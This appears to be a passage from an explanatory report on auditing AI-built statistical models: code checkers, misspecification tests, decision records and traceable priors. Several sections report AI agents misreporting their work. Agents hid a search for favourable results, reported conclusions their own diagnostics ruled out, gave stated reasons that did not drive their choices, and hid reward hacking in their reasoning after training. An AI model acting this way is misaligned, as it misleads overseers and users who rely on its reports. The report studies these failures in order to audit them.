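The researchers built two checkers, SafePyMC and SafeStan. SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model before fitting. It rejected all 20 faulty programs in a test set and accepted the one honest program, but it can never catch every fault, because Python code can alter a model at run time. SafeStan is part of the compiler for Stan, a more restricted language. It rejects `target +=`, Stan's command for adding to the score, and allows only built-in distributions. It also requires every modelled data variable and every unknown parameter to appear in exactly one sampling statement.

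A lighter version of SafeStan screened 4,800 programs during training and penalised eight, five of which had only mentioned `pm.Potential` in a comment. In samples checked by computing the full total, the researchers found 11 faulty programs among 961 from unscreened runs and none among 218 from the SafeStan run. At the unscreened rate, 218 programs would contain only two or three faulty ones, so finding none is weak evidence that screening helped. The proof is much better evidence, although it covers the small language and not the checker's own code.

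The restriction also excludes some legitimate models. Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 distinct Stan models from the web, asked a language model to translate each into SafeStan, and ran both versions to confirm that the results matched. No change was needed for 315 models, and 406 needed minor changes, together 62% of the total. The other 442 needed a substantial rewrite or had no equivalent.

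The most common obstacle, in 164 models, was a flat prior with no limits. Such a prior has an infinite total, so the model has no valid marginal likelihood, although its posterior can still be sound. Another 40 models needed a built-in command for mixtures. Replacing the flat priors with wide but proper ones and adding a mixture command would raise the share of compatible models to 79.5%. Models for censored data are among the harder cases. For example, if the grid company's meter could not register loads above 130 MW, the usual Stan code would use `target +=` to add the log-probability of a peak beyond that limit, and SafeStan would reject it.

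For models that fit, the auditor no longer has to check by eye that every term in a long program belongs to a proper distribution, which is tedious and, as the "regularisation" example shows, easy to get wrong. The auditor does have to trust the checker, and the researchers note that it can't prevent failures such as numerical overflow. The rules also don't test whether a model is true, so the normal and Student-t versions of the power-line program both satisfy them.

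### Faults that leave a mark in the data

Testing can find some of the proper but wrong models. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 200 cases with 14 kinds of misspecification, which means that a model's assumptions don't match the process that produced the data. The faults included a normal distribution for data with outliers, a missing variable, and a model of counts that allowed too little variation. Every faulty program ran without an error and had a correct counterpart, the reference program.

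The researchers tested the programs with methods that statisticians already use to criticise models. They simulated data from each fitted model and compared its mean, spread, largest value and number of zeros with those of the real data. They also examined the sampler's diagnostics and measured how well the model predicted data left out of the fit. The last test needs a standard of comparison, since a poor score may only mean that the data are noisy. The detection rate depended on what standard was available:

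| Method | Faults detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Checks without a comparison model | 62% | 2% |
| Adding a simple classical regression model | 68% | 2% |
| Adding the best of a small library of standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Adding the correct reference program | 88% | 2% |

The unit tests checked only that a program compiled, ran and returned finite numbers of the right shape. They were bound to score zero, because Xu and colleagues had chosen faulty programs that all ran. Such tests can also do harm, since language models repaired 27% of the faulty programs when told that the program had passed its unit tests, compared with 36% when told only that the probabilistic model might be wrong. A grid company would not have the correct reference program, so 62–78% is the more realistic range, and even that applies only to small, classical models. The researchers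 left out some harder families, such as mixtures, for which the sampler failed even on the correct program and caused false alarms.

Simulation-based calibration, a common test that uses only data simulated from the model itself, detected 5% of the faults, the same as its false-alarm rate.

Xu and colleagues also asked nine language models to write programs from neutral descriptions of a task. Of the programs that ran, 15% to 47% were misspecified, depending on the language model. These models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so current rates may be lower.

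Xu and colleagues count a fault as visible in the code if a competent programmer could identify it from the source without seeing the data. Using a Poisson distribution for counts that vary too much for it is an example of a fault that isn't visible, because the Poisson is a standard choice for counts and a reader would need the data to see the excess variation. With the reference program available, the tests detected 93% of the faults that readers could not see.

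One visible fault, a link error, was among the hardest to detect by testing. The program used the result of a straight-line formula directly as a probability, cutting it off at 0 and 1 instead of applying the function that keeps it between them. The full set of tests caught link errors of this type only 26% of the time, because the resulting model often matched the statistics being checked. This suggests that reading and testing can each catch faults the other misses, but Xu and colleagues decided themselves which faults were visible and did not ask people to find them.

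### What is left for the reader

Some mistakes can get past both the language rules and the tests. One example is the power-line program with `Normal(mean, spread**2)`, which passes a variance where a standard deviation belongs. It satisfies all three of Karwowski and colleagues' rules because the result is still a proper distribution. Kanda and colleagues' system applies other rules while a language model writes the program, checking among other things that each distribution exists and that its arguments have valid names and values in the permitted range. The squared spread is positive, so it meets these requirements too. Predictive tests are also unlikely to detect the mistake, since the predictions hardly change. A person who knows what the argument means can find the mistake in that one line.

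Predictive tests also can't distinguish the model in which air conditioners cause the peaks from the one in which factories do, but the auditor can read the program to see which cause it uses and ask an engineer whether that is right.

The auditor also has to check what the program's variable names refer to in the world. The variable `readings` might hold hourly averages, while the line's limit of 154 MW might apply to momentary peaks. The program would run despite this mismatch, and its forecasts of hourly averages could be excellent. To find the mismatch, someone has to compare the code with the meter's documentation and the line's specification.

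The program also can't show whether the builder considered growing demand before keeping the mean constant.

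## Do the documented reasons match what the builder did?

An auditor needs the builder's written account of its modelling decisions to learn whether the builder considered growing demand. But the builder can leave a decision out, describe it wrongly, or give a reason that had little to do with the choice. The auditor needs a different check for each of these failures.

### What a useful entry contains

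A useful entry for a modelling decision gives the choice, the alternatives, the reason, the evidence for that reason, and how changing the choice would affect the conclusion. The table shows an entry for the distribution in the power-line model. One alternative is the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians often use for yearly maxima. All the figures assume a mean of 104 MW and a standard deviation of 10 MW.

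| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Choice | Normal distribution for the yearly peak |
| Alternatives | Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom; Gumbel |
| Reason | Simplest option for a first model. Nothing about how yearly peaks arise supports it. |
| Evidence | None of the 30 readings exceeds 134 MW. The probability of such a record is 96% under the normal distribution, 82% under the Student-t and 70% under the Gumbel, so the readings barely separate them. |
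| Effect on the average peak | None |
| Effect on the yearly chance of a peak above 154 MW | 3 in 10 million under the normal distribution, about 1 in 1,000 under either alternative. The company's limit is 1 in 10,000. |

After reading the entry, a planner who needs only an average peak can ignore this decision. The engineer can see that the line passes only under the normal distribution, which the builder has no good reason to use. If the builder had instead written that the normal distribution is a standard choice for continuous data, that would have been true, but the engineer would have learned none of this.

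### Standards written for human modellers

Statisticians and simulation modellers already have reporting standards. In the Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines (2021), John Kruschke asks researchers to explain the likelihood and the priors, check what the priors imply, report whether the sampler converged, describe the posterior, and share enough material for others to repeat the analysis. He also asks them to report how the results change under different priors. For the power-line model, that sensitivity analysis would miss the main problem, because the chance of an overload depends far more on the shape of the likelihood than on the prior for the mean.

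Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details) in 2006 so that readers could understand a simulation of interacting individuals and rebuild it from its description. Modellers list the simulation's purpose, its entities and their variables, the order of events, the starting conditions, the input data and how each process works. A 2020 update added a place for the reasons behind the design. ODD therefore suits a model of a whole environment better than Kruschke's guidelines do, but modellers can follow it without showing how their conclusions depend on each choice.

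Both standards assume that the people who write the description also made the choices and can answer questions about them. When the builder is an AI, an auditor also needs the instructions it received, the version of the language model, and a link from each statement in the description to the lines of code that implement it. Neither standard requires these. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) argues that researchers should disclose their exact prompts as they do code and data, because the paper's experiments showed that prompts can change the conclusion.

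### How much the choices matter

Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left the other decisions to the agents. One of the three hypotheses was that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The researchers used four language models and five prompts. Some prompts described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and others asked the agent to search for the analysis that most favoured it. An AI reviewer then read the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 of them.

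The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking prompt than under the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Removing the runs that failed the review narrowed this gap but did not close it. Prompts that only expressed a belief about the hypothesis had a modest effect. The strongest prompt also included an instruction not to mention the search for favourable evidence in the reports, so someone who read only a report might not have suspected it.

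The agents' estimates varied with choices such as the number of control variables and how they calculated standard errors, but Bertran and colleagues did not rank these choices. Gao and Xiao (2026) ranked such choices in *When AI Analysts Disagree*. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and asked each agent to estimate yearly trends in six properties of the market. For each property, the table gives the width of the range that holds the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points a year, and the choice that explains most of the variance.

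| Property | Width of middle half | Most influential choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or number of shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | Logarithms or original values | 88% |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithms or original values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
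| Realised spread (a measure of trading costs) | 5.28 | Weighting of trades | 14% |

Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both can be right, because share prices rose over the decade. But a reader who sees only "trading volume grew" can't tell which quantity the agent measured.

One choice explains most of the disagreement for three of the six properties and at most about a fifth for the others. In another comparison, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), fifteen coded decisions explained 16% of the variance in estimates from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 4% in those from human teams and 0.2% in those from Claude Code. Claude Code's final verdict on the hypothesis, however, depended closely on those decisions. A short list of major choices can therefore explain a verdict and still leave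 most of the variation in the estimates unexplained.

Agreement between agents is also weak evidence that a choice is safe. When Gao and Xiao repeated the task with 35 Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A company that used only Codex might have thought this choice was settled. All 150 Claude agents estimated change by fitting a trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study. Gao and Xiao think the wording of their instructions may explain part of this difference. Even so, a builder's list of alternatives may omit methods that the builder rarely or never considers.

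### Decisions missing from the report

Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, measured how many decisions in an analyst's code also appear in the written report. Their system uses language models to link the two:

1. It divides the script into spans, so that every line belongs either to an analytic decision or to a category such as plotting or loading files. If any line is left over, the system rejects the division and tries again.
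2. It divides the report into separate claims.
3. It links each decision in the code to the claims that describe it, and keeps the line numbers and sentences so that a person can check the link.

A decision without a matching claim counts as silent, as the constant mean in the power-line program would if the report never mentioned it.

Balaji and colleagues applied the system to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' football analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to 19 analyses of the same data by human teams that had shared their code. The system found 3,946 decisions, or about 18 per analysis. From the prose alone, it recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human analyses. Between 7% and 9% of decisions were silent, which is one or two in a typical analysis.

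The share of decisions that the report never mentions is much smaller than the share that the system could not recover from the prose. Many of the other unrecovered decisions are presumably described too vaguely to identify without the code. For example, "We adjusted for player characteristics" doesn't specify which characteristics the analyst used. An auditor who has only the report may therefore miss about a third of an AI agent's decisions, even though the report leaves few of them out entirely.

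The human reports did worse, so an auditor should not assume that a human statistician would have left a fuller record. But Balaji and colleagues caution against a direct comparison, because there were only 19 human analyses and the system recovered their decisions less reliably. The AI agents also had an advantage, because Bertran and colleagues had prompted them to document all their methodological choices. The silent share is uncertain too. It roughly doubled when a different language model did the linking, and the researchers have not established which result is more accurate.

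In a second part of their study, Gao and Xiao examined ten published papers from a management journal. AI agents reproduced each paper's main result, listed alternative choices, discarded those they judged invalid and ran the analysis with combinations of the rest, 1,755 in total. The choices that most affected the conclusions often received little or no discussion in the papers. They included a data-cleaning rule and the level of clustering, which determines which observations an analysis treats as related when it calculates uncertainty. When authors identified and explained an important choice, the reanalysis often supported them. The ten papers were not a random sample, but an auditor could reasonably start with the decisions that the builder did not explain.

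A fixed checklist would catch only some of these decisions. Bertran and colleagues had drawn up a list of decisions for the football data, and ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91% of them. But 60% of the most common decision points that ForkSCOPE found were not on the list. Open-ended analysis revealed choices such as switching off all software warnings and trying out specifications in code that the agent did not hand over. An auditor who starts from the code is more likely to notice such choices, although code that the builder never delivered appears only in the full logs.

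### Reports that contradict the run

A report can also describe a decision wrongly. For example, the power-line builder might write that it tested the model on five unseen readings when its code had fitted the model to all 30. When the AI football reports mentioned a decision, the description matched the code about 92% of the time, compared with about 85% for the human reports. An auditor can find such errors by comparing each statement with the code.

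It is more serious if the report relies on evidence that the builder's own run had shown to be invalid. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, tested for this with 97 tasks modelled on industrial quality control, a field with explicit rules about what an engineer must establish before each analysis. For example, capability indices compare a process's variation with the limits it has to meet. They are meaningful only if the process is stable, so an engineer whose control chart shows an unstable process should not calculate them.

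At 40 points in these workflows, the researchers prepared matched datasets. Some justified the next analysis, and others required the agent to stop or take a different route. Across 13 language models, the agents were right on average 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% when they should have stopped or changed route. In 272 of the cases where the agent should have stopped or changed route, it reported the correct diagnostic value, yet it took the wrong route in 201 of them. In 174 of those errors, the correct diagnostic came before the forbidden analysis in the record of the run.

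Those scores count a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent never uses its result. To find out what the reports concluded, Peng and colleagues asked certified quality-control experts to review 60 decisions by 11 of the agents without knowing which agent had made them. The agent should have stopped or changed route in 40 of these decisions, and the automatic scorer had recorded an error in 32 of those 40. The experts found that 17 of the 32 reports stated a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence had ruled out. The other 15 withheld the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. After weighting the sample to represent all such decisions, Peng and colleagues estimated that reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of them (interval 31% to 61%).

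Telling the agents that they could stop helped some of them. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on decisions where it should not have continued, but fell from 82% to 67% where it should have continued. With the same permission, the other 12 models' accuracy remained below 50% on decisions that required stopping or changing route.

In a Bayesian model, the equivalent mistake would be to see from the diagnostics that the sampler had failed and report the forecast anyway. An auditor can detect this by comparing the diagnostics with the conclusion, without redoing the analysis. But the auditor needs the record of the run as well as the final report.

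### Reasons that did not drive the choice

A builder can describe a choice accurately and still give a reason that did not determine it, and normally nobody knows what did. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) controlled one influence in an experiment reported in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They assigned AI agents opposing beliefs on four scientific questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, but gave them the same data and the same instruction to analyse them rigorously. Each agent tried 100 specifications and chose one to report.

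On the immigration question, the two groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the share of immigrants. This was 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare support, a gap of 0.8 points remained. The assigned beliefs therefore influenced the results, although no agent had instructions to reach a particular answer.

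The agents' written reasons concerned statistics. Two agents with opposing beliefs obtained nearly identical, mostly negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated the estimates as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries probably distorted the result, then used models that adjust for them. That adjustment is defensible, so a reviewer would have had no reason to object. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics read summaries of 40 final analyses, sampled from all four questions, that did not reveal the assigned beliefs. For 31 of the analyses, most reviewers found no major error.

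Other research suggests that language models' explanations of their own behaviour only partly reveal what they will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models predicted another model's behaviour more accurately when they could read its explanations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested individual reasons directly. Small open models chose between several candidate answers, each with a short profile, then named a fact they said was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile already contained the fact. When the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked the model to choose again. As a control, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of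 similar length instead.

With one group of three models, the missing fact had more effect than the control. When only one of the two sentences moved the choice to the rejected candidate, that sentence was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the control. Rastogi found no clear effect with three other models, or when the original three had six candidates to choose from instead of four. The models tested are much weaker than the ones a company would use to build a world model in late 2026, so the rates may not carry over.

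Training can weaken the connection between a model's reasoning and its behaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If a developer trained a builder to write explanations that reviewers like, the builder's decision record could likewise improve even if its decisions did not.

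### Changing the choice and running again

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it refers to and running the builder again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this method to explain unexpected behaviour in language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was explaining a program that contained this function:

```
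function randomNum(max, min) {
    return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the wrong range for the function, such as 2 to 9 for `randomNum(10, 2)`, which returns values from 2 to 11. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that the parameter names caused the error. After they renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. A complete investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped predict which edits would change its behaviour.

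The same test would work for the power-line model. Suppose the builder wrote that it chose the normal distribution because the readings contain no outliers. The auditor could add a reading of 150 MW, run the builder 30 times, and count how often it still chose the normal distribution. As a control, the auditor could do another 30 runs with an ordinary reading of 105 MW added instead. If the builder chose the normal distribution equally often in both cases, the absence of outliers probably did not affect its choice. The auditor could also remove the 154 MW limit from the prompt. If the builder then switched to a Student-t, it had probably chosen the normal distribution to make the line pass.

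The repetitions are necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper on self-explanations, warns against treating a single run as definitive. Without the control, an auditor could mistake the effect of any edit for the effect of the stated reason. In Rastogi's clearest result, even an irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when it was in the rejected candidate's profile than when it was in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned.

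The auditor also needs to know whether the choice affects the conclusion, whatever the builder's real reason for it was. To find out, the auditor changes the program, for example by replacing `Normal` with a Student-t, and fits it again. If the conclusion stays the same, a poor reason does little harm. Refitting also tests the builder's claims about robustness. In five of the ten papers that Gao and Xiao examined, the paper's data contradicted an explicit assurance about an analytical choice. One paper stated that a different level of clustering would not change the results, but all its main estimates lost statistical significance when the agents made that change. The reanalyses took a median of about three hours of agent time and cost a median of $56 per paper.

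The test's result depends on which alternatives the auditor tries. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI systems reran published analyses with altered choices, and experts examined five of the resulting cases. In two, the alternative was probably less defensible than the original choice, and in the other three it only slightly qualified the original paper's conclusions. A changed result therefore doesn't by itself show that the original choice was wrong. Different AI analysts also noticed different problems. For 41 of the 55 affected findings, only one analyst found a problem.

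Omitting an alternative can make a conclusion look too secure. For one of Gao and Xiao's papers, 10% of the analyses supported the published conclusion when they all allowed for different trends in the groups being compared. A language model from another company never proposed that adjustment, and 46% of its analyses supported the conclusion. Gao and Xiao recommend combining proposals from several models. Someone who knows the subject still has to decide which proposals make sense.

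Rerunning can also show whether the written record is complete. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents one human team's description of its football analysis and let them fill in whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result, so the missing details made little difference. The grid company could give several builders its model's decision record, without the code, and ask them to rebuild the model. If their estimates of the yearly chance of an overload ranged from 3 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, the record would have left out something important, possibly the distribution.

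## Where did the priors come from, and how can that be checked?

A written record may explain why the builder used a normal prior centred on 100 MW without showing where the 100 came from. To find out, an auditor has to trace the number to a source outside the builder, such as a manual, a paper, a person or a data file. Some of these sources leave more evidence to check than others.

| Source of the prior | What an auditor can trace | What can still be wrong |
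|---|---|---|
| Convention or software default | The manual for the version used | The default may not suit the units or the problem |
| Published studies | The citation and the reported value | The study may concern different conditions, or the very data under analysis |
| Human experts | Who answered, the questions, the answers and the method for turning them into a distribution | Experts are often overconfident |
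| An earlier dataset | The data and the code that turned them into a prior | Conditions may have changed |
| A language model's recall | The prompt, the model version and the reply | Nobody can follow the number further back |

A prior based on an earlier dataset leaves the best audit trail, because an auditor can rerun the code. A prior based on expert opinion can also leave a good one. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes statistical software that stores an identifier for each expert and the method used. If an expert expects 35% of patients to respond to a drug, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the software converts those two numbers into a distribution, and an auditor can repeat the conversion.

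When a language model recalls a prior from memory, an auditor can't trace the number back past the model's reply. Asking the model for a reference doesn't help much unless it looks the paper up, because a recalled citation needs as much checking as a recalled number.

### How much a prior weighs

Suppose the grid company has started paying factories to close on hot days, and they complied on 6 of the first 10 calls. The builder gives the compliance rate the prior Beta(18, 2). A beta distribution describes an unknown proportion, and its two numbers act like counts of earlier successes and failures. This prior therefore has the same effect as a record of 18 successes in 20 earlier calls. The update adds the new counts to the old ones:

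Beta(18 + 6, 2 + 4) = Beta(24, 6), with mean 24/30 = 0.80

A uniform prior, the Beta(1, 1) of the coin example, would instead give Beta(7, 5), with a mean of 7/12, or about 0.58. The factories' record is 0.60, so the builder's prior raised the estimate by 20 percentage points.

The figure of 20 is the prior's effective sample size, the number of observations that would carry the same information. For a normal prior on a mean, it is the variance of a single reading divided by the variance of the prior. If yearly peaks have a standard deviation of 10 MW, the power-line prior `Normal(100, 20)` has an effective sample size of 10²/20², or a quarter of one reading. The prior `Normal(104, 1.8)`, which might have come from the company's own 30 readings, has an effective sample size of about 31, close enough to 30 that an auditor should be suspicious.

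*Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them* (Oke, 2026) recommends translating a prior into data in this way and examining the source of those data as critically as the source of the study's own data. For Beta(18, 2), the auditor would ask which 20 calls the prior stands for, which factories received them and how hot it was. If nobody can answer, the company has given 20 imaginary calls more weight than 10 real ones.

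A single effective sample size can be misleading for more complicated priors. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) reports a prior, built partly from past control groups, that was equivalent to 227 observations. Adding a new control group of ten raised the effective sample size by 58, to 285, because the new results agreed with the old ones and the analysis gave less weight to the prior's deliberately vague component.

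In a prior predictive check, an auditor simulates data from the prior alone, as with the power-line program without its `observe` line. Under Beta(18, 2), the factories comply with six or fewer of ten calls in only 3.6% of the simulations. The real result is therefore surprising under this prior, a mismatch statisticians call prior-data conflict. The factories may have had an unlucky start, or the builder may have overestimated them. Penn's software reports five measures of conflict, but Penn points out that all five depend on the distance between the prior and the data relative to the spreads of both, so they are not independent evidence.

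A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors. Suppose the company can rely on the scheme only if the true compliance rate is above 70%.

| Prior | Effective sample size | Posterior mean | Probability that the rate exceeds 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(18, 2) | 20 | 0.80 | 91% |
| Beta(9, 1) | 10 | 0.75 | 72% |
| Half Beta(18, 2), half uniform | Depends on the data | 0.63 | 36% |
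| Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.58 | 21% |

The prior in the third row is an equal mixture of a uniform distribution and Beta(18, 2). The observed result was 3.6 times as probable under the uniform distribution as under Beta(18, 2), so the share of Beta(18, 2) falls from 50% to 22%. Such a mixture limits the damage from a bad prior, but someone still has to choose the starting shares.

Oke advises analysts to report a reference analysis without the informative prior, as the last row does here. The scheme looks dependable in the first row and doubtful in the last, so the company's decision depends on where the 18 and the 2 came from. The 91% is a fair figure if they come from 20 real calls to the same factories in similar weather, but not if a language model supplied them from memory.

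### When the language model already knows the data

A language model can count data twice without opening the data file, because its training text may have included the data or an analysis of them. A reader could not detect this from the model's reply or from a citation to an apparently separate study.

A prior predictive check can't catch this error and may even hide it. Suppose the ten calls had appeared in a published report and the language model had drawn on it to propose Beta(7, 5). That prior agrees with the ten calls, so it would pass the check. The posterior would be Beta(13, 9), with a mean of 0.59, close to the correct 0.58. But its standard deviation would fall from 0.14 to 0.10, as if the company had made nearly twice as many calls.

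The danger is greatest with public data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tables word for word. The grid company's private readings are safer, unless the company has published its yearly peaks in annual reports.

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, tested seven language models on eight public tables with multiple-choice questions. The models had to fill in missing cells of a row in some questions and pick the one real row out of five in others. The researchers repeated the questions on altered copies of each table. One copy had codes in place of names and categories, and another kept each column's values but drew them independently, which broke the links within rows. A model that succeeds on the real table but fails on the copy with broken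 links is probably using knowledge of how the real rows fit together.

Silvestri and colleagues found evidence of prior exposure to four of the eight tables. Tests that asked models to recite the data had missed some of this exposure. On Adult, a widely used table of incomes, none of the six models tested this way completed a row correctly in 250 attempts. However, Silvestri and colleagues count any result significantly better than random guessing on the real table as contamination, and general knowledge of the subject could also produce such a result.

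Tests of this kind check whether a model remembers rows of the data, but a prior can be contaminated even if the model remembers none. A model that has read the conclusion of an earlier regression on the same data can set its priors to match.

### Hidden names, new data and swapped descriptions

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, used several controls to separate memory from more general knowledge. They asked two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for priors on regression coefficients. A coefficient gives the change in an outcome, such as a house price, when one input rises and the others stay fixed. For each coefficient, each model had to give a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason. Zou and Liu then fitted regressions to as few as 20 observations and measured the errors on unseen data. They compared these errors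 with those from standard priors centred on zero, using 100 random splits of each main dataset.

The anonymised condition replaced the inputs' names with labels such as `feature_1` and removed the description of the problem. Claude then gave every coefficient the same default prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gemini's means were zero or close to it on all 28 problems. The useful information in the priors therefore came from the names. But names could prompt a model either to remember a housing dataset or to reason about houses, and hiding them removes both cues, so this test can't distinguish memory from reasoning.

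Testing priors on data newer than the language model can rule out the possibility that it memorized the data. Zou and Liu collected 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026, too recent to be in Gemini's training data. Gemini's priors reduced prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard prior when only 20 sales were available for fitting. The advantage fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100. The priors could still reflect how size and location affected prices in earlier years, but that is legitimate prior knowledge because it doesn't come from the new sales.

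The researchers also attached descriptions to the wrong columns. When the columns had neutral names, Gemini's priors followed the misplaced descriptions in all 20 arrangements. But shuffling the descriptions left the priors almost unchanged on 17 of 28 problems when the columns kept their real names. An auditor who tries this test should therefore change the names too.

In another test, Zou and Liu described three problems from physics and economics without giving the formulas. Gemini's prior means had the right sign for every relevant input and were exactly zero for every irrelevant one, but their sizes were wrong. This suggests that a language model can work out the direction of an effect it has not memorised, and that an auditor should check the size separately.

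### Are the recalled priors any good?

Compared with the best standard prior on each of four main benchmarks, the language models' priors were clearly better on one and slightly better on two. On the fourth, which used real Californian house prices, Claude's prior gave an average error about 25% higher, mainly because of a few extreme test cases. Zou and Liu then wrote a selection rule and used it to find 18 more problems. With 20 observations, Gemini's priors reduced the error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six of these problems, made little difference on eight, and increased it by 9% to 57% on four.

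Averaging 20 of Gemini's replies was no more accurate than using a single reply, because the errors were nearly the same each time. The errors had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated draws, rewordings of the prompt and the two companies' models. An auditor should count 20 such replies as roughly one opinion, because a builder that treats them as 20 independent experts gets a very narrow prior in the wrong place.

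Much of the shared error arose because the language models tended to give each input's effect considered alone, whereas a regression coefficient measures the effect with the other inputs held fixed. In the power-line example, air conditioners and factories both use more power on hot working days, so a prior of this kind could include some of the factories' load in the air conditioners' effect.

The stated uncertainty was also unreliable. Depending on the dataset, the language models' 95% intervals contained from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients. Zou and Liu therefore suggest taking only the centre of the prior from the language model and estimating its width from the data, or using a mixture like the one in the compliance example. In a test with deliberately random coefficients, estimating the width from the data reduced the harm of a wrong centre by about three-quarters. Most of these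 findings come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Late 2026's strongest models may give better priors, but priors produced from memory would still be just as hard to trace.

### Priors built from papers

*Distribird* (2026), a system by Süli, Eigner and Hollós, replaces recall with a literature search. The user names a parameter, describes it, gives its unit and context, and can add physical limits. Language models then carry out these steps:

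1. They check whether the parameter is a recognised, measurable quantity and write search queries.
2. They search two academic databases, rate the papers for relevance and read the full texts.
3. They extract the reported values. If they find too few, they widen the search.
4. The software fits a distribution, giving more weight to relevant papers and larger studies.

The software's method for setting a prior depends on the number of usable values. With five or more, it chooses the best-fitting of up to five types of distribution. With two to four, it uses a normal distribution cut off at the physical limits and widens the spread by half. With one, it sets a prior and marks it as low confidence. With none, it sets a wide prior and marks it as uninformative.

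The output includes the queries, the papers, each extracted value with its surrounding text, and the values the system dropped. For the incubation period of COVID-19, one run kept 85 values from 43 papers and dropped 12 as less relevant. A reviewer can open any of the papers and reverse a decision.

Süli and colleagues tested the system on 24 parameters from ten scientific fields, using three open models on a single processor. They measured the distance between each prior's peak and the value that best fitted real data, as a share of the allowed range. Average accuracy was 66% to 68%, compared with 62% to 69% when they asked the same models directly for a prior. The search therefore gave the user the trail but no measurable gain in accuracy. It used around a million tokens (units of text) and typically took 20 to 40 minutes per parameter.

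A full record of a prior's sources doesn't make the prior correct. For the rate at which water moves through saturated soil, Distribird found two values and centred its prior on 200 when running on one language model, but found nine values and centred it on 2,927 when running on another. An auditor who saw only the two priors would have little basis for choosing between them. The record shows how many values each prior rests on and where those values came from.

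The system also has to recognise when the literature contains no evidence about a parameter. Süli and colleagues tested this with only five bad requests, which is a very small sample. Two were for invented parameters, including a "mumblesnort_factor", and three were for real quantities that exist only as settings inside software. Distribird ran each request on three models and flagged all 15 cases. It classed eight as likely invalid and seven as suspicious, a label that marks a request for review without rejecting it. When the researchers put the same requests directly to six language models, 11 of the 30 replies contained a confident, informative prior, and none included a warning that the parameter might not be real. On the 24 genuine parameters, Distribird never gave the "likely invalid" label, but it marked 29% of its results as suspicious.

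Searching the literature can also reintroduce the double use of data, because the search may find papers that analysed the same data the model is fitted to. One of the test datasets was the Hudson Bay Company's record of lynx and hare pelts, which ecologists have analysed many times. A relevance rating would tend to keep papers on those pelts because they are highly relevant to the model. The auditor has to check for this overlap, but can use the citations to do so.

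### Two medical examples

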